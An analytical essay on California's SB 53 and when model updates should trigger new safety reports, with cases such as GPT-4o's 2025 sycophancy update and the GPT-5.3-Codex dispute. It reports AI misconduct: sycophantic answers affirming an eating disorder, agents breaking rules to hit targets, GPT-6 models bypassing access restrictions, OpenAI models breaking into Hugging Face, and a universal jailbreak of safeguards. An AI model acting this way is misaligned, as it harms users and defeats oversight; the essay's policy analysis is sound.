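California's *SB 53*, enacted in 2025, requires a developer to publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, regardless of how it compares with other models. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, so a lightly retrained version of a model above the threshold is also a frontier model.

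Every developer of such a model must report its release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on those uses. The report must also include the company's website and a way to contact the company.

A large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, has to add summaries of:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results
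- how far outside evaluators were involved
- what else it did to follow its safety framework for that model

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A developer therefore doesn't have to report that an update handles conversations about self-harm worse than the old version did.

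The law also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A large developer that breaks its framework, or fails to publish a required report, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty. Smaller developers also have to publish the basic report, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

In its analysis *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill's approach "very light-touch". To meet opponents' concerns, legislators had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement that independent audits begin in 2030. Gallagher argues that the lower penalty deters little when OpenAI is valued at $730 billion. A $1 million fine is the same share of that valuation as 14 cents is of $100,000.

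### The legal minimum and a typical card

A developer can meet the requirement by including the information in a system card, but leading companies' cards typically contain much more than is required. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026 for a coding model, is one example.

| Subject | Legal minimum, smaller developer | Legal minimum, large developer | GPT-5.3-Codex card |
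|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks | Nothing | Summary of assessments and results | Four biology tests and three hacking tests, with methods and limitations |
| Outside testing | Nothing | Extent of involvement | Findings from British and American government testers |
| Safeguards | Nothing | Summary of steps taken under the framework | Design of the filters and results of attacks on them |
| Everyday harmful content | Nothing | Nothing | Scores by category |
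| Accidents, such as deleting a user's work | Nothing | Nothing | A dedicated test |
| Comparison with earlier models | Nothing | Nothing | On most tests |

A summary of the outside testing could leave out a lot. In about 10 hours, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on many harmful requests. With up to 200 tries per request, the jailbreak succeeded on 77.8% of a set of prohibited cyber requests. A report that said only that the institute had tested the safeguards might have satisfied the rule on outside evaluators, but it would have sounded much more reassuring.

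### Which updates count?

SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report, but the law doesn't define "substantially modified". Two companies could therefore make the same change to similar models, and only one would have to publish a new report.

California's Attorney General can't define "substantially modified" by regulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that earlier drafts let the office make rules on the law's definitions, but the final version instead has the state's Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027 and must cover the definitions of frontier models and developers, but they don't have to address the meaning of "substantially modified".

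SB 53 requires a developer's framework to explain how the developer decides that a model has been "substantially modified" enough to require disclosure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the law, never uses that phrase. Its rules for updating a report apply only to models covered by the EU AI Act. The closest it comes to a general rule is saying that OpenAI "may" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, partly to decide whether the report needs an update, but it doesn't say how much change would require one.

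New weights released under an old name could clearly require a new report if the change is large enough. A mode that runs the same weights for longer probably doesn't, because the modifications the law mentions, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, are kinds of training. A change in filters wouldn't either, for the same reason. Longer runs and filter changes can both alter what users can do with a model, so a developer could make a product considerably more dangerous without having to publish a new report.

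### Previews count as releases

The law is clearer about when a release begins. A developer deploys a model, even one labeled "experimental", when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If the law had applied in March 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the computing threshold, Google would have had to publish a report on the first day of public access, three weeks before it published the model's first card.

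A limited release can also require a report. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected cybersecurity partners 13 days before the wider launch. If the partners were mainly using it to defend software, the model's report was due the day they got access. Google could argue that they were mainly evaluating the model.

Several releases since January 2026 raise questions under the law, assuming that the models are above the threshold:

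| Release | First known access in 2026 | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Deep Think update | 12 February | Gemini 3.1 Pro card, 19 February |
| Grok 4.20 | By 10 March | Card dated 7 April |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July | Card dated 14 July |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October (selected users) | None on Google's list of cards by 23 November |

These dates don't prove a violation. The companies may have published transparency reports separately from their cards, though the law requires them to publish the reports "clearly and conspicuously". Google could also argue that Deep Think's underlying model wasn't substantially modified, but that would be difficult if subscribers were already using the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

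It is hard to tell how much the law has sped up publication. OpenAI published same-day safety results for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law but before it took effect. xAI's delays have shortened, but its documentation for Grok 4.5 was still six days late under a rule that requires publication by launch.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act will soon require a public transparency report before or at the deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model. An amendment added this requirement, which is modelled on California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Large developers will also have to explain in their frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a report, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

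Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules. That office could define "substantially modified", which no regulator in California has the power to do.

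The EU has more detailed rules on updates, but they result in less published documentation. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, whose safety chapter covers the most capable models. Under its framework for following the code, OpenAI will update a model's report if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". Further training, a serious incident, or a new way of using the model that materially increases risk could do this. This standard is broader than "substantially modified", since a model can become riskier without any change to its weights.

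OpenAI will also consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It won't consider an update necessary if capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. OpenAI releases models frequently, so the last exception could apply fairly often.

According to CIO Dive, the documentation required by the code is for review by EU officials. OpenAI likewise calls its governance framework the "publicly available summary" of a fuller document. After an update, a developer could therefore give EU officials a long new report while showing customers only what it chooses to put in a system card.

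### The compliance documents

Anthropic was the first major developer to say how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). On 19 December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework as its legal compliance document and said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. It also called for a federal law requiring developers to publish system cards at deployment and update them if a model is substantially modified.

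Gallagher criticises the legal framework as "significantly thinner" than the voluntary policy, because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding protections to them. California can enforce only this less demanding document. There is still a reasonable case for keeping two documents, since a company would probably make fewer ambitious promises if it could be fined for breaking any of them.

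Anthropic had said SB 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments. Two months after publishing its compliance framework, it openly dropped the promise to pause from its voluntary policy. SB 53 probably wouldn't have prevented this even if the promise had been in the compliance framework, because a developer can weaken that framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

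OpenAI published its own compliance document on 28 May 2026, almost five months after the law took effect. In the announcement, OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. In the governance framework, it says it records its assessments in a "Model Report", its name for what California calls a transparency report, and also publishes details in system cards or elsewhere.

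This wording suggests that OpenAI's system cards and its legal reports are different documents, although the law would let one document serve as both. OpenAI doesn't say in the framework where the public can find the Model Reports. The introduction to the GPT-5.3-Codex card mentions the Preparedness Framework but not SB 53. If OpenAI stated in each card whether it serves as the legal report, readers would know where to look and could spot a missing report much more easily.

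### The first public test: GPT-5.3-Codex

Less than six weeks after the law took effect, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken it, citing GPT-5.3-Codex's lack of misalignment safeguards. These safeguards are meant to stop a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity as a precaution, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level.

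*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the allegation on 10 February. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said it had meant the framework's "ambiguous" rule to apply only to models that could also work alone for long periods. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown this ability in indirect tests, and the company's own experts agreed.

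The critics disputed both parts of this reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that from reading the documents, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me." The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also said OpenAI should have clarified any confusing rules before the release.

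Most of the Midas Project's evidence for the allegation came from OpenAI's own card, where the company disclosed the High rating and the lack of robust autonomy tests. OpenAI also wrote in the card that its monitoring of the model inside the company checked activity only after the fact, and so wouldn't be "adequate for a Safeguards Report". Publishing nothing would have been risky for OpenAI too, because failing to publish a report carries the same maximum penalty as breaking a framework.

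OpenAI's good faith might not decide the case either. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. A court would probably have to decide what the framework required. If OpenAI's note in the card changed the rule instead of explaining it, OpenAI may also have had to publish a revised framework within 30 days.

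A similar complaint about a new model would probably be harder to bring now. Since May, OpenAI's legal document has been the governance framework, in which the company says it will adopt "appropriate" protections but doesn't tie misalignment safeguards to a high cybersecurity rating.

### What the Attorney General has done

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. A week later, Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta was setting up an AI accountability programme. In a separate matter, his office was then investigating non-consensual sexual images generated by Grok.

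The safeguards at issue in February came up again in July, after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during testing. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment protections for models used internally.

In September, Bonta's office opened a formal investigation into the break-in, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The office served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

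California sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that the state also calls OpenAI a "public nuisance".

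The lawsuit concerns cybersecurity incidents, and it is unclear whether it includes a claim under SB 53 or mentions GPT-5.3-Codex. If it includes an SB 53 claim, a court could give the first ruling on what the law requires. But the state could win on public nuisance, a much older legal claim, without the court deciding when an updated model needs a transparency report.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

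In August 2026, between the Hugging Face break-in and the lawsuit, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and meet stricter cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The company had lobbied against the bill a year earlier (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

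Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI software company AI Squared, suspected that the extra costs could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had told Newsom in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs but young companies often couldn't. The worry about competition is weaker if the new duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as most of the law's current duties do.

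The proposals Quiroz-Gutierrez describes would do little to help someone reading about an update. They concern what happens inside a company before release and would leave "substantially modified" undefined.

### Would GPT-4.1 need a report today?

OpenAI said it didn't write a system card for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". Under SB 53, that reason would not be valid if the model's training used more than 10²⁶ operations. The model wouldn't be exempt for being weaker than o3, or for being released only through the API, since outside developers count as third parties.

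OpenAI hasn't said how much computing power it used. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. A model with one trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens would come out just above the threshold:

6 × (1 × 10¹²) × (17 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶

OpenAI has published neither number for GPT-4.1, so outsiders can't do this calculation. The smaller mini and nano versions are less likely to have reached the threshold. If OpenAI trained them to imitate a larger model, it is unclear whether the larger model's training would count towards their totals.

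If GPT-4.1 fell below the threshold, OpenAI could release it today without a transparency report, no matter how many businesses adopted it. If it was above the threshold, OpenAI would have to summarise its catastrophic risk assessments by launch day, which the Safety Evaluations Hub never did. But OpenAI could still leave out how GPT-4.1 compared with GPT-4o on jailbreaks and conflicting instructions.

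## Is a rise in capability the right test for a new card?

Most of the rules developers have set for themselves, and most disputes over missing cards, depend on whether an update made a model more capable. Capability is a good guide to when a developer should repeat its most expensive tests, but a worse guide to whether users need new safety results. An update can make a model behave worse without making it more capable, as OpenAI's update to GPT-4o did in April 2025.

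### The case for a capability test

The most serious risks depend on what a model can do. A model that can't find unknown flaws in software won't help anyone break into a well-defended hospital network, even if it complies with every request. So it makes sense for a developer to look most closely at models that can do something dangerous their predecessors couldn't.

Testing also takes a lot of skilled work. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviews each candidate for release. It runs automated tests, checks safety, has experienced staff talk to the model at length, and tries it on a small number of users. For models that may be at the frontier, it also tests for severe harms, such as help with bioweapons, and has people inside and outside the company attack the model. If OpenAI did all of this for every update, it would have less time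 to design better tests. Anthropic gave a similar reason for lengthening its testing interval in 2024.

OpenAI changed its Instant models, which handle everyday chat, six times between 22 January and 28 May 2026, or about once every three and a half weeks, according to its *Model Release Notes* and *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). One update did little more than improve the model's tone and cut back on teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". By Campsie and colleagues' count, six full cards of average length would have come to about 184,000 words, most of them repeated. The most important update was GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May, which was the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as High for both cybersecurity and biology. Readers could easily have missed its card among five others of the same length.

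In *GPT-5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes*, Mowshowitz called GPT-5.1's short card disappointing but understandable, provided OpenAI could be "super confident" that capability had risen only marginally. Mowshowitz also worried that if a new version number leads people to demand a card and "a bunch of expensive work", OpenAI might call the next model "5.0-Nov8".

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

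In the year after it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI made five major updates to the version in ChatGPT, focusing on personality and helpfulness. It trains each update on examples of ideal answers and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI decides how much weight each gets.

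OpenAI's April update combined several changes that had each looked good separately, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and its research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of the release process. OpenAI went with the good results over the testers' doubts, and later said this was "the wrong call".

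OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April. Its release note mentioned "subtle changes" that made the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes", but users complained about other behaviour. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one person pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first explanation of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

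By Sunday the problem was clear to OpenAI. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) found the company's first explanation "relatively thin", but compared the longer one of 2 May to a good postmortem after an outage.

A test based on capability wouldn't have required a card for this update. OpenAI said the model was better at solving problems in science and mathematics, but claimed nothing that suggested new dangers. It says it describes its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches", and it had expected this update to be fairly subtle.

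A card probably wouldn't have warned anyone either, because OpenAI's test results were reassuring and the only warning came from its testers' impressions. A rule about when to publish can't make up for a missing test, but a rule requiring OpenAI to disclose its testers' doubts might have helped.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with behaviour block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It also promised to let volunteers try a model before launch in some cases, and to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", but it didn't promise a system card for every launch.

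OpenAI has kept these promises unevenly. By November 2025 it had made emotional reliance part of its standard review. But the release notes had no entry for one version of o4-mini before OpenAI withdrew it in June 2025. OpenAI withdrew that version after less than a week because its monitoring had detected more flagged content. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time, and accidentally also reduced it for users who had chosen the "Extended" setting. The release notes mention this only in an entry dated 4 February. The entries for Instant updates in February, March and May 2026 describe better tone and style but mention no known limitations.

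### How much does behaviour change between versions?

A model's behaviour can change a great deal while its name stays the same. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested models by having another AI model play a user sliding into delusion or conspiracy theories, in 20-turn conversations with 14 different openings. They compared their results with an earlier project's results from the same openings. In August 2025, the API version of ChatGPT's GPT-5 model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and encouraging delusions, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. In early October, under the same API name, the balance had reversed by a similar margin.

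The sample was small and GPT-5 was the judge, but GPT-4o's results were about the same on both dates, so a change in the testing method probably doesn't explain the reversal. The researchers may have detected OpenAI's update for sensitive conversations, which came out on 3 October. Mowshowitz thought that update changed how GPT-5 handled potentially unsafe situations much more than the release of GPT-5.1 did, although only GPT-5.1 got a new version number.

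Newer models don't reliably behave better. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), which its researchers have since extended to 2026 models, puts agents in 40 simulated jobs where breaking a rule could help them meet a performance target. The researchers compared older and newer models from nine product families. The rate of misconduct fell in five families and rose in four. Only two of the changes were too large for chance to explain, and both were increases:

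| Models compared | Misconduct, older model | Misconduct, newer model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% |

The scenarios are artificial, AI models judged the results, and OpenAI released several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. Still, a developer that assumed the older model's results applied to the newer one would have been badly wrong in both cases.

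In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) also found changes in both directions. They gave the same 726 hostile prompts to two generations of models from four companies and had people rate the harm in the answers. Attacks succeeded less often on the newer Mistral and Alibaba models but more often on the newer GPT and Claude models, which also refused less often. The paper's figures for the size of these changes are inconsistent, so only the direction is usable.

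Changes over shorter periods are harder to establish. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual test, reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day but failed one for safe encoding the next. The researchers suspected a silent change to the infrastructure, but models' answers vary, so a single failure could be chance.

Changes in reasoning time, like the one OpenAI made in January 2026, may affect safety as well as quality. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers were no worse than those of a copy trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, it behaved worse as the share of harmful advice rose. A few hundred tokens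 of reasoning were enough to hide most of the change, so a modest cut like OpenAI's might not reveal much. But a developer that tests only with reasoning on could miss a problem that appears when a customer turns reasoning off to save money.

Behaviour also matters more for catastrophic risk once a model has dangerous capabilities. A worse jailbreak score might mean more rude or offensive answers from a weak model, but if OpenAI rates a model High in biology, refusals help keep its knowledge from someone trying to make a weapon. OpenAI has rated its everyday chat models High in biology since GPT-5.5 Instant, so an update to one of them can raise catastrophic risk just by weakening refusals.

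### Four possible triggers

A rule could require a safety document when any of the following happens:

- The updated model is more capable than the best models already available.
- It is more capable than the model it replaces.
- Its behaviour on safety tests has changed by more than a set amount.
- The developer gives it to new users or adds new tools.

For six of the updates that caused argument or regressed, these triggers often give different answers.

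| Update | Above the frontier? | Above its predecessor? | Behaviour changed? | New users or tools? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Yes | Yes | Unclear, since Google changed its tests | Yes, when Google opened it to all Gemini users |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | No | Yes | Yes, in outside tests | Yes, when it reached ChatGPT in May |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | No | Slightly at most | Yes, but OpenAI had no test for it | No |
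| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | No | Slightly | Small declines on some tests | No |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Little on ordinary harms | Yes, selected API users |
| GPT-6 Luna, October 2026 | No | Yes | Yes, including in tests for teenagers | Yes, when it reached free users |

The frontier trigger would have required only two documents, both from Google. The predecessor trigger adds GPT-4.1 and GPT-6 Luna, which businesses and free users were about to adopt in large numbers, so it is the better of the two capability tests for customers. But it still wouldn't have required OpenAI to publish anything about the GPT-4o update, which caused the most obvious trouble of the six.

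Only the behaviour trigger could have covered the GPT-4o update, and only if someone had measured the relevant behaviour. But it couldn't replace a capability trigger. The model behind Deep Think scored almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro on ordinary harmful content but was more capable in cybersecurity, so a developer that looked only at harmful content could have skipped publishing the document.

The access trigger has a practical advantage, because a developer knows before any testing that it is about to open a model to free users. The trigger would have required documents for the same four updates as the predecessor trigger, although the one for GPT-4.1 would not have been due until a month after the API launch. But it wouldn't apply when a developer retrains a model and offers it to the same users as before.

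GPT-6 Luna shows that the choice of trigger also affects which tests a developer repeats. News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026) reported that Luna would begin rolling out to free users on 8 October. OpenAI had published its safety results the day before. On emotional reliance among users under 18, Luna scored 0.734, compared with 0.927 for GPT-5.6 Luna, according to *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The failure rate on these deliberately hard cases more than tripled, from 7.3% to 26.6%, while OpenAI's ratings for cybersecurity and biology stayed the same.

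OpenAI deserves credit for also running the tests for teenagers and publishing the poor score, though it still released the model. If it had repeated only the tests that a capability trigger is meant to prompt, it would have published two unchanged ratings and missed the result parents most needed.

### Can a developer apply a capability trigger before testing?

A developer that tests only after a rise in capability has to guess whether there has been one. Ordinary benchmarks can help, but they can mislead in both directions. Deep Think's extra computation raised its score on abstract puzzles but produced no measurable gain in cybersecurity. An updated model could also get better at laboratory work without scoring much higher on general tests.

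The usual answer is to test in stages. The developer runs cheap automated tests on every update and brings in experts only if the scores rise. This is sensible, but it weakens the cost argument against publishing. When the developer decides that an update doesn't need a full assessment, it already has the automated results that support the decision. Publishing them would take a few pages and little extra staff time.

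A behaviour trigger has the same problem, since it requires testing first. But developers usually run the relevant tests anyway. In May 2025, OpenAI described its safety checks as part of the review of any new model candidate, large or small.

### Who decides?

Developers apply these triggers themselves, under the kind of commercial pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic. That pressure can sway their decisions even when they act in good faith. In April 2025, test users liked OpenAI's new GPT-4o but a few testers had vague doubts, and OpenAI understandably preferred the evidence in favour of launching.

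Gallagher argues that independent audits aren't enough if companies write the standards themselves, because an auditor could confirm that a company had followed rules designed to be easy to meet. She points to American accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the standards and a federal regulator supervises it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would set the goals and licensed private bodies would work out the technical methods.

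The policy writer Dean Ball has argued that California's law may be stronger because it doesn't prescribe methods, since the technology changes too fast for officials to define the best standards. That's a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but a weaker objection to letting a standards body set them, because it could revise its tests every few months.

### A short document for every update

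Abraham and Bucknall propose that a developer's response depend on the kind of change. A large gain in capability, a new dangerous ability or a significant change in refusals would require a full re-evaluation. If a model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts drifted beyond a threshold, the developer would have to update its documentation. A change to a component such as the system prompt, filters, tools or computing budget would need only a log entry within a fixed period. OpenAI's reduction in reasoning time would fall into this group, and logging it promptly would have taken almost no effort.

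The hardest part is deciding how much drift is too much. *RADE* (2026) includes a simple measure, which is the share of requests that two consecutive versions of a system handle differently:

D = P(gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x))

Here x is a request, and gₜ(x) is what version t does with it, such as answering or refusing. Suppose the old and new versions each refuse 100 of the same 1,000 requests, so the refusal rate stays at 10%. If the new version answers 30 requests that the old one refused, and refuses 30 that the old one answered, D is 60 in 1,000, or 6%. Someone should review those 60 requests, particularly the 30 that the model used to refuse.

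Even 6% might be partly noise. Kaplan cites a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave different answers to 2.8% of repeated questions in one case and 7.0% in the other. Kaplan therefore recommends first comparing a model with itself to measure how much apparent change is random. The method can then reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points.

A rule that required a full card after any statistically significant change would also produce many false alarms. OpenAI's addendum on sensitive conversations covered 13 categories of content. If a developer tested an unchanged model in 13 independent categories, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. Averaging all the categories into one score would avoid this, but Kaplan found that an overall score can miss a real change concentrated in one or two areas.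 A better rule would require developers to publish the results for every category, but to investigate further only after large or repeated declines.

RADE's measure wouldn't have flagged the GPT-4o update if the old version had answered a question soberly and the new one with flattery, because both versions would have answered. Abraham and Bucknall's drift test might have, because it can compare the overall pattern of a model's wording without anyone having to think of sycophancy in advance. But it could also flag harmless changes, such as the removal of teaser phrases. It would work best as a signal that people should read a sample of the answers.

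Developers may also train models to do well on any fixed set of tests, as Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge. They suggest changing the tests regularly, or letting qualified outsiders run some that the developer hasn't seen. Even then, the scores can be hard to interpret. In one test of the October models, GPT-6 Sol bypassed access restrictions 28% of the time and Luna 15.9%. OpenAI said the models often justified this by noting that the environment was artificial, so they could behave better in real work than these scores suggest.

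A useful standard document could be short. It would state what changed and when, compare the new version with the one it replaces on a fixed set of safety tests, and explain which older dangerous-capability results still apply and why. It would also list known limitations, as OpenAI promised in 2025, and any serious doubts among testers. Developers would publish a full card when a model became much more capable or reached a new risk level.

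OpenAI already publishes documents close to this. Its addendum on sensitive conversations had only four sets of results, and its October 2026 update for Sol and Luna was 24 pages long. Better formatting could also shorten full cards. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) reports a pilot study in which a structured template cut the prose in model cards by about 38% without losing facts. A 30,700-word system card cut by that much would still be about 19,000 words long, so a short document would be more useful for most updates.
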